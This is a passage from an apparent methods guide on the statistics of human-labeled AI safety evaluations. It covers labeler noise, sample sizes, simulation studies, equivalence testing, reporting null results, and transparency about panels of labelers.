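Comparing two rare rates is even harder, and label accuracy matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a new model halves the rate of unsafe replies from 2% to 1%, and labelers are right 80% of the time. The next table shows the sample size each system would need for 80% power if labelers err independently and in the same way on both systems.

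| How the team labels | Replies per system | Labels per system |
|---|---|---|
| One label, always right | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| One label, right 80% of the time | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Majority of three such labels | 26,000 | 77,000 |
| A second label only for flagged replies, counted as unsafe if both labelers flag them | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Labeling each reply once takes slightly fewer labels in total than majority voting, as the budget argument predicts. Having a second labeler recheck flagged replies takes fewer still, because it removes four out of five false alarms while adding labels for only about a fifth of the replies. However, this method misses more of the unsafe replies, and it would estimate the old system's unsafe rate at 5.2% when the true rate is 2%. It is therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating the rate, unless the team corrects for the error rates.

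### Simulating a comparison between two systems

Formulas like these need an assumption about how people's labels vary. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology instead built simulations from datasets in which several people had labeled each item. The version by Pandita and colleagues works as follows:

1. Fit a response model to the real labels. In DICES, the chatbot-safety dataset, people's answers average about 59% "safe", 10% "unsure" and 31% "unsafe", and the model also captures how much these shares vary between conversations.
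2. Create N artificial items, each with its own shares, and draw K human answers for each.
3. Create system A by drawing K more answers from the same shares, so that A matches people as well as possible.
4. Create system B in the same way, but replace a fraction of each item's shares with random noise. In the main results the fraction is 30%.
5. Score A and B against the human answers, and record the difference.
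6. Repeat this 1,000 times, and compare the differences with those from simulations in which A and B are equally good.
7. Vary N and K to find the smallest number of human labels, N × K, that gives a p-value of 0.05 or less.

The number of items and labelers needed depended on the metric. Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far the system's whole distribution of answers is from the human one.

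| Dataset | Labels for accuracy | Best K | Labels for total variation | Best K | Items this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

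In every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one metric, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always worked best with more than 10 labels per item. For accuracy, one or two labels per item worked best in four of the five datasets. Pandita and colleagues explain that more labels per item outvote B's noise, so B's most common answer matches A's more often. Having fewer items also makes the accuracy scores less stable. With 2,500 toxicity labels, A scored higher than B in 86% of simulations with one label per item, but in only 23% with 250 labels on each of ten items.

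Korn and Welty describe a budget of around 1,000 labels as encouraging, and it is for statistical significance. But six or eight conversations are too few to test a chatbot's safety. So few items are enough in the simulation because B is worse than A in the same way on every item. A real model might improve on self-harm and get worse on weapons, and detecting this takes many prompts of each kind.

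The simulated systems produce labels, as a judge model or a toxicity filter does, so the results apply less directly to a comparison of two chatbots whose replies people label. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to that case by dropping the human reference answers and modelling the ratings each system's outputs receive.

The simulated difference was fairly large. In the toxicity and DICES data, replacing 30% of B's distribution with noise gave accuracy gaps of about 4 and 6 percentage points at the budgets in the table. A team looking for a smaller gap would need more labels. Pandita and colleagues note that they tried only one kind of noise and did not check their recommendations by collecting new data.

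### Why five to ten labels per item can be too few

Homan and colleagues ran a similar simulation for numerical ratings on seven datasets, mostly of offensive or abusive language. System B's mean rating for each item differed from the human mean by a random amount, up to a set maximum. They scored each system by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its mean rating for an item and the human mean.

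| Largest shift in B's ratings | Labels needed, toxicity data | Best K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 100 |

Halving the shift raises the number of labels needed four- or fivefold. Other datasets required more labels. For hate speech in tweets about Brexit, the simulation needed 10,000 labels for the largest shift and 100,000 for the middle one, and none of the budgets tried was enough for the smallest. The one exception to the preference for many labels per item (a high K) was a large collection of hate-speech comments, where five to ten labels per item worked best for the middle shift and one was enough for the largest.

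Collecting only a few ratings per reply can hide a real difference between two systems scored on how closely their average rating matches people's. Suppose individual ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. System A's true average matches people's exactly, and system B's is off by 0.05. With five ratings from people and five from each system, the expected error is 0.101 for A, all of it due to chance, and 0.109 for B, so the real difference almost disappears. With 100 ratings from each, the expected errors are 0.023 for A and 0.051 for B.

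When a team subtracts one system's average score from the other's, random errors in opposite directions cancel as items accumulate. This noise doesn't cancel in an average absolute error, because absolute errors are never negative. Adding items makes that average more precise but doesn't remove the part that noise contributes, so the team has to reduce the noise within each item.

Homan and colleagues conclude that even with 1,000 items, a team needs at least 25 labels per item to find a significant difference in mean absolute error, so five to ten labels are too few for that purpose. They count a budget of items and labels as sufficient when the average one-sided p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a power of about 75% if the estimates are roughly normal. Their finding concerns small differences in how closely systems match people's average ratings, and it should not be treated as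 a general minimum for safety evaluations.

### When the same people label many items

Both simulations treat every label as if it came from a different person. In practice, one person usually labels many items, and someone who is strict about one conversation will often be strict about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, published in May 2026 by the same researchers, measures how much this matters.

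The researchers resampled real labels from datasets that record who gave each one, instead of fitting a response model. On DICES, one version of the simulation drew a new set of people for each conversation, while the other used the same set for every conversation. The toxicity labelers had worked in batches of 20 comments, so for that dataset the second version kept the same people within each batch. In both versions, A's answers came from real labelers, and B's were similar except that the researchers changed a fraction of them at random.

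| Comparison | Fresh people for each item | Same people across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy, 30% changed, 5,000 labels | p = 0.019 | p = 0.045 |
| DICES, accuracy, 20% changed | 25,000 labels needed | 50,000 not enough |
| Toxicity, accuracy, 30% changed | 500 labels needed | 2,500 labels needed |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error, 30% changed | 500 labels needed | 1,000 labels needed |

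The toxicity budget also rose from 500 to 2,500 for three other metrics. This fivefold increase is approximate because the simulation tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true increase could be between about twofold and tenfold.

The differences between systems here are large. Changing 30% of B's answers on DICES lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and 5,000 labels from the same people were barely enough to detect the drop. On the toxicity data, the gap was about 6 points.

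The low budgets for the toxicity data may be too optimistic. Each comment had only five labelers, so simulating a larger panel meant reusing the same people's answers, and so few people can miss disagreement that a larger pool would reveal. When the researchers kept only five of the DICES labelers, the DICES results began to resemble the toxicity results.

Another limitation of the DICES simulation is that the same K people label every conversation, so K always equals R, and K = 1 means that one person labels everything. The results therefore confirm the danger of relying on a few people, but they can't show how well 100 people would do if they divided the conversations among themselves, with one label for each. On the toxicity data, where different batches had different labelers, one label per comment remained the best choice for accuracy even after the correction.

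The two methods gave conflicting results for accuracy on DICES. The fitted model favoured one label per conversation, while resampling favoured 40, even with new labelers for each conversation. A team whose labelers disagree as much as those in DICES should therefore run a simulation on its own pilot data before relying on either result.

### Teams of eight to ten

Another line of research uses Rasch models, which educational testers developed to separate how hard a question is from how able the student is. A version for rated performances adds the rater. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, applied it to five DICES labelers who answered six questions about 100 conversations. For each answer, the model is

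log-odds of the higher of two adjacent answers = conversation's level − question's difficulty − labeler's severity − threshold for that answer

The labelers' severities spanned 2.49 on this scale, so the odds of a higher answer differed by a factor of 12 between the labelers at the two ends. With only two possible answers, if the one with the lower odds said "yes, harmful" 10% of the time, the other would say it about 57% of the time on the same material.

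"Severity" is a confusing name here because a severe labeler is one who gives low scores, and low scores mean little harm (the researchers coded "no" as 0 and "yes" as 2). The "most severe" labeler was therefore the most permissive toward the chatbot.

Pairs of labelers gave exactly the same answer between 28% and 63% of the time, with no correction for chance. The analysis also gives a separation reliability of 0.99 for the labelers. This means that the labelers differ in severity and that the differences are measured precisely, not that the labelers nearly always agree. A low value is therefore better when labelers are meant to be interchangeable.

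A larger 2025 Rasch analysis of 36,400 safety ratings, also led by Niu, supports using teams of eight to ten labelers. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a team of that size reaches a panel reliability of 0.80 if single-labeler reliability is about 0.3. If single-labeler reliability is 0.20, the Krippendorff's alpha that Omar and colleagues found in DICES, the same team would reach only 0.67 to 0.71, and reaching 0.80 would take 16 labelers.

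A reliability percentage describes how reproducible the labelers' average rating would be for each conversation. It doesn't measure how many labels are correct or how likely the evaluation is to detect a difference between two chatbots. A benchmark that publishes a safety score for every conversation may well need eight to ten labelers on each, but a team that needs only the average difference between two chatbots doesn't need reliable scores for individual conversations.

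### When one label per item is enough

The advice to label each item once, from Dorner and Hardt's theorem and the stable-ranking study of translations, applies to measuring average performance or ranking systems, because errors on individual items then average out. The simulations that support 50 or 100 labels per item measure how closely a system matches the spread of human opinion, which a single label can't show. Omar and colleagues needed only about 100 items with three labels each because they were testing whether a model can stand in for one labeler.

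Even for an average difference, one label per item is best only if new items are cheap. In the variance formula for a measured difference, another item reduces both the item term and the residual term, while another label on the same item reduces only the residual. If an item costs c times as much as a label, the most efficient number of labels per item is

K = √(c × residual variance / item variance)

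With the earlier standard deviations of 0.60 for the residual and 0.40 for items, the best number of labels per item, K, is 1.5 × √c, where c is the cost of an item divided by the cost of a label. If an item costs no more than a label, K should be one or two. If an item costs four times as much, perhaps because a biosecurity expert has to write it or an agent has to run for hours, three labels per item are worth paying for.

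Whatever value of K a team chooses, it still needs enough different people, because only more labelers reduce the labeler-by-system term.

### A worked plan

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new chatbot gives acceptable replies to difficult prompts more often than the old one. Labelers mark each reply acceptable or not. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, and it can easily get more prompts.

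The team starts with a pilot of 50 prompts and ten labelers, all of whom judge both systems' replies to every prompt. For each labeler and prompt, the team subtracts the old system's score from the new one's, which gives 500 differences. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains how to separate the sources of variance in such a table by comparing mean squares, which measure how much the averages vary:

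residual variance = residual mean square

item variance = (item mean square − residual mean square) / number of labelers

labeler-by-system variance = (labeler mean square − residual mean square) / number of items

Mean squares of 0.36 for the residual, 1.96 for items and 0.68 for labelers give variances of 0.36, 0.16 and 0.0064. The standard deviations are therefore 0.60, 0.40 and 0.08, as in the earlier example. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits a similar model to ratings of whole dialogues, with separate terms for the dialogue and the annotator.

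The team can't tell from the pilot whether a label reflects the labeler's settled reaction to a particular reply or a momentary slip. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that separating such effects takes repeated trials. The team doesn't need to separate them to choose N and R, since both effects shrink at the same rate, but repeated trials would show whether more careful labeling could help.

Ten labelers give a poor estimate of how much labelers differ. The estimated labeler-by-system standard deviation is 0.08, but its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 0.20. Planning with 0.08 would be risky, so the team uses 0.125, an upper bound that the true value has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding. The team then compares four designs that each use 750 paired judgments, or 1,500 labels.

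| Design | Standard error | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 750 prompts, 5 labelers, each prompt judged once | 6.2 points | 37% |
| 375 prompts, 30 labelers, each prompt judged twice | 3.8 points | 75% |
| 750 prompts, 30 labelers, each prompt judged once | 3.5 points | 82% |
| 750 prompts, 60 labelers, each prompt judged once | 3.1 points | 90% |

The team chooses N = 750, K = 1 and R = 30, so each labeler judges 25 prompts. Sixty labelers would be better if recruiting and training them were free, but for many teams recruiting and training would cost more than the labels.

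The team assigns prompts to labelers at random within each type of harm, so that nobody gets only the self-harm prompts. The same person judges both replies to a prompt, in random order and without seeing the systems' names. A second labeler judges both replies to 125 of the prompts, which gives 250 replies for estimating kappa. These give an interval of about ±0.10 if the labels are balanced and agreement is near 80%, although replies to the same prompt are not fully independent.

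The main analysis leaves out these second labels. The team calculates each labeler's average difference over their 25 prompts, then runs a t-test on the 30 averages. The averages are independent because no two labelers share prompts, and the variation among them comes from the prompts, the labelers' tastes and the residual. A t-test on all 750 differences would not account for the labelers' tastes and would make the result look too certain.

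Before collecting the labels, the team checks the plan by simulation:

1. Draw 30 labeler effects, 750 prompt effects and 750 residuals, using the pilot's variances and the more cautious figure for labelers.
2. Add a true difference of 10 points, and run the planned t-test.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the test finds a significant difference.
4. Repeat the whole exercise with a true difference of zero. About 5% of the tests should be significant, and a much higher rate means that the analysis is wrong.
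5. Try other plausible values for the variance the pilot measured least well.

The t-test's slightly wider margin reduces the chosen design's power from 82% to about 79%, and power with five labelers from 37% to about 25%. If the labelers' standard deviation were 0.20, the top of the pilot's interval, power with 30 labelers would be only about 60%. Spreading the same 750 prompts over 60 labelers would raise it to nearly 80% without requiring more labels.

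The plan would not settle questions about rare harms. Even if labelers reliably noticed serious failures and found none in the new system's 750 replies, the failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.4%.

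## How to report a study that finds no effect

Suppose a developer labels replies without help and finds a gain of 10 percentage points, then recruits the 30 labelers in the plan above and finds a gain of 1 point. The developer may not want to publish the second result because it looks like a failure. But if it stays private, readers will keep relying on the 10-point figure. Publishing only successes also inflates the average published gain.

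Even an inconclusive result is useful, because other researchers can combine it with their own. Combining five similar studies, each with different labelers and a standard error of 4.2 points, would give a standard error of about 1.9 points. This works only if teams publish their results whatever they find.

The team also has to describe the result correctly. "Not significant" means that the data would not be surprising if the systems were equally good, but the same data might be no more surprising if one system were much better.

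### Equivalence testing

Before claiming that two systems are about equally good, a team has to choose the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision, such as whether to replace the old system. If the team sets it at 5 points, an equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction.

The usual version combines two one-sided tests, one of whether the true difference is above −5 points and one of whether it is below +5. The team can claim equivalence if both are significant at the 5% level, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval (the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors) lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at one end.

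With an estimated gain of 1 point and a standard error of 4.2, the 90% interval runs from about −6 to 8. Either system could be better by more than 5 points, so the result is inconclusive. With a standard error of 2.0, the interval runs from about −2 to 4, which supports equivalence within the 5-point margin. Reporting only "no significant difference" would make these two results look the same.

| Estimated gain | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
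|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | −7.2 to 9.2 | −5.9 to 7.9 | Inconclusive |
| 1 | 2.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Equivalent |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Significant, but too small to matter |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.1 to 13.9 | 6.7 to 13.3 | A gain larger than the margin |

If the standard error is above about 3.0, the 90% interval is wider than the range from −5 to 5, so the study cannot show equivalence whatever the result. Even with a standard error of 2.0, a study of two equally good systems would show equivalence only about 61% of the time.

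Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a standard error of 2.0 requires about 1,800 prompts shared among 60 labelers. With 16 or fewer labelers, no number of prompts would be enough. If one person labeled 1,300 prompts and the analysis left out the labeler-by-system variance, the standard error would also appear to be 2.0, but it would actually be 8.2. The team would then be claiming that the systems are equivalent based on one person's preferences.

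Labelers' random mistakes can also make two systems look equivalent when they aren't, because labelers who are right 80% of the time measure only 0.6 of the true gap. An interval of −2.3 to 4.3 points for the measured gap therefore becomes −3.8 to 7.2 for the true gap, which extends beyond the margin. To guard against this, a team can include some replies in which an expert has planted serious errors. If the labelers miss those errors, their failure to find a difference between the systems is only weak evidence that the systems are equivalent.

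*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) illustrates the difference between statistical significance and equivalence. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that make a model work in steps or split a task among several calls. The equivalence margin was set in advance at ±2 points. Two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. With 60,112 evaluations in total, both drops were statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. In a smaller experiment, changing the format of factual questions lowered scores by 1.0 point. That drop was not significant, and the data did not establish equivalence either.

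Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. On questions that tested whether models flatter users or agree with their mistakes, the third scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. A change that makes no difference on average may therefore still make a particular model worse or increase a particular type of harm.

### Null results about safety

A safety study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a team checks 300 replies from each of two systems and labels them all correctly. If one system gives harmful replies 2% of the time and the other 4%, about 70% of such studies will find no significant difference. A developer could then release a new model that gives harmful replies twice as often as the old one, or a safety team could abandon a filter that cuts harmful replies by half.

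If "no significant increase" counts as reassurance, a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to run a small study. Requiring evidence that any increase is below a set margin removes that incentive, because a small study can seldom provide it. This one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, uses only the upper end of the 90% interval. If each system gave six harmful replies out of 300, the upper end would be about 1.9 points, so the true rate could have nearly doubled from 2%. A 5-point margin would be far too generous for such a study, because it would allow the rate to more than triple.

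A reassuring result can also come from a test that fails to bring out what a model can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes tests from which Meta concluded that a model had no dangerous hacking abilities. On a retest, the score on one set of those tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests catching such mistakes by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports.

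### Helping people check a model's answers

Scalable oversight is the study of how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation Bias*. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest among those who had sent none. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, which would raise their scores without anybody catching the model's mistakes. The pattern did not appear on a reading task, where few people could have known the answers themselves.

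Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an older language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who consulted it were right 69%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research. The half with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and the other half 74% (p = 0.19).

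This null result is informative because it shows that an 8-point improvement on these questions is very unlikely. Recchia and colleagues planned the study to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and their published standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the effect of roughly −3 to +1 points. The interval allows for differences between people but treats the 48 questions as fixed, so the suggestions might work better on other questions. Recchia and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tested, and say the result is little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

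Recchia and colleagues had registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance, along with a plan to recruit people in two waves. People who received suggestions did significantly worse in the first wave of 67 people, but there was no significant difference in the second wave of 39. A team without a plan could have stopped after the first wave and announced that the suggestions were harmful. Recchia and colleagues report the results of the separate waves as exploratory. They also report a planned secondary analysis in which confidence in the correct answers rose slightly less among people who received suggestions. "No overall advantage" therefore describes the result better than "no effect".

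### AI help in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a much less certain null result. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that modelled steps in making a virus. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used the models.

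The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They clearly describe the trial as underpowered, but their abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is stronger than the main result supports.

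Other results pointed to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with language models were more likely to reach the step. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The scope of the result also matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Comparing models with the internet fits this definition, but the trial covered only novices, mid-2025 models and a laboratory that supplied the equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. On computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,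 In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A developer who cited the laboratory trial to show that today's models give novices no dangerous help would be overlooking that the trial may have missed a real effect and that it tested older models.

### Missing a standard set in advance

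A team can also get a disappointing result about its labels. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, evaluated a service that lets AI systems search scientific papers. Both work for Redpine, which sells it. As scored by a judge model, answers written with the service covered 80.1% of the required facts, versus 70.2% with web search alone.

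Three experts labeled a sample of the answers to check the judge. Before the labeling began, Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha among the experts: 0.80 for whether an answer stated a required fact, and 0.667 for whether it stated, contradicted or did not address the fact. The experts reached only 0.53 (interval 0.42 to 0.65) and 0.49 (0.38 to 0.59). Dorm and Vesterbacka disclosed that both values fell short and declined to call the judge adequate, although it had passed the alternative annotator test against all three experts. The disclosure is to their credit, because a company has a reason to lower its standards after a result like this.

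The missed standards still weaken the main claim. Using the expert labels to correct the judge's estimate gives a gain of 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0, so the expert labels do not establish a gain across the full set of questions. An abstract should report a disappointing check alongside the result it qualifies, but this one gives the 80.1% and 70.2% without mentioning that interval or the missed standards.

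### What a panel study should report

Readers can judge a panel study, whether or not it found an effect, if the team reports:

- who the labelers were, how the team recruited them, and any ties they had to the authors or the developer
- whether the labelers knew which system wrote each reply, and how often they could guess
- the number of items (N), labels per item (K) and labelers (R), and how many items each person labeled
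- agreement before any discussion or adjudication, with confidence intervals and the counts behind it
- the main result for each labeler, and the result with each labeler left out in turn
- every individual label, with a code for the person who gave it
- the analyses and margins fixed in advance, and any later changes

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a useful standard for independence: evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Labelers who don't meet this standard can still take part if the study's write-up discloses this.

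Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, show why it matters when agreement is measured. They built a benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals and estimate that researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. They had researchers discuss disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only labels the researchers felt strongly confident about. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark with clear answers, but the 77% does not describe how often researchers agree about proposals in general.

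Leaving out each labeler in turn shows whether the result depends on one person. Suppose five people label the same items, and their individual labels give gains of 9, 1, 0, −2 and −3 points. The average is 1, but it falls to −1 without the first labeler. Readers would want to know whether that person built the system. Individual results are much noisier when each labeler judges only some of the items. In the plan with 30 labelers, each person judges only 25 prompts, so the standard error of one person's gain is about 14 points, and some labelers will stand out by chance.

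Registering a plan means depositing a dated copy in a public archive before collecting the data. The plan should set the margin, because a team that has already seen an interval from −2.3 to 4.3 can choose a margin of 4.5 and claim success. It should also specify how the team will combine votes, treat answers such as "unsure" and decide whether to exclude a labeler. ClinicalBench's author-excluded analysis, which Stinard made the main result after seeing the data, shows how much such choices can matter.

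A team can change its registered plan as long as it discloses the change. Gringras found that some registered questions did not measure a safety property, so Gringras kept them as a control and added a new benchmark in a public addendum. In a post about the same study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reports that three of five registered predictions about the direction of effects were wrong. Without registration, readers might never have learned of these wrong predictions. Gringras describes registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

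### Anthropic's advice and current practice

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety evaluations. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built, so the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. In guidance linked to its grants for wellbeing research, Anthropic advises researchers to check automated graders against expert labels, report the agreement and read a sample of transcripts. In earlier statistical advice, Anthropic recommends publishing a standard error with every score.

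The list above applies the same principles to the labelers by adding questions about how well they agree with one another and how much the result depends on each of them.

Benchmark developers currently disclose much less than this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), the review of 210 safety benchmarks mentioned earlier, found that developers usually acknowledged uncertainty in a disclaimer and typically gave a single figure without a confidence interval. Only 34% of the benchmarks specified which risks they covered. The review recommends that developers also state whose values they used to judge harm, such as those of experts or of the communities affected. Doing so includes describing the labelers.

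### Cost and privacy

Most of the list requires no extra labels, which matters because evaluation budgets are limited, as Korn and Welty note. The team already knows who its labelers were and what each of them answered, and it can write a short plan in a few hours. Recruiting more labelers does cost money, but a team can divide the same number of labels among them. A team that can afford only one labeler can still report this and limit its claim to that person's judgment.

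Privacy is a more serious concern, because labels can reveal people's views on politics, religion or sex. Replacing names with codes protects the members of a large panel fairly well if the team doesn't publish detailed personal information with the labels. It protects a panel of three specialists much less, because colleagues might recognise them from their field and years of experience. Dorm and Vesterbacka released anonymised ratings from one of their expert panels but withheld the individual labels used to check the judge, so outsiders cannot recalculate those alphas.

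Teams can protect labelers' privacy and still publish some of their data. They can describe a small panel as a group instead of linking each person's background to a code. They can publish tables of how often each pair of labelers gave each combination of answers, which is enough to calculate kappa without revealing what anyone said about a particular reply. They can also share the full labels with other researchers under a confidentiality agreement. Labelers should know about these arrangements before they agree to take part. Authors who label their own system's output have already put their names on the paper, so privacy is no reason to hide which labels are theirs.
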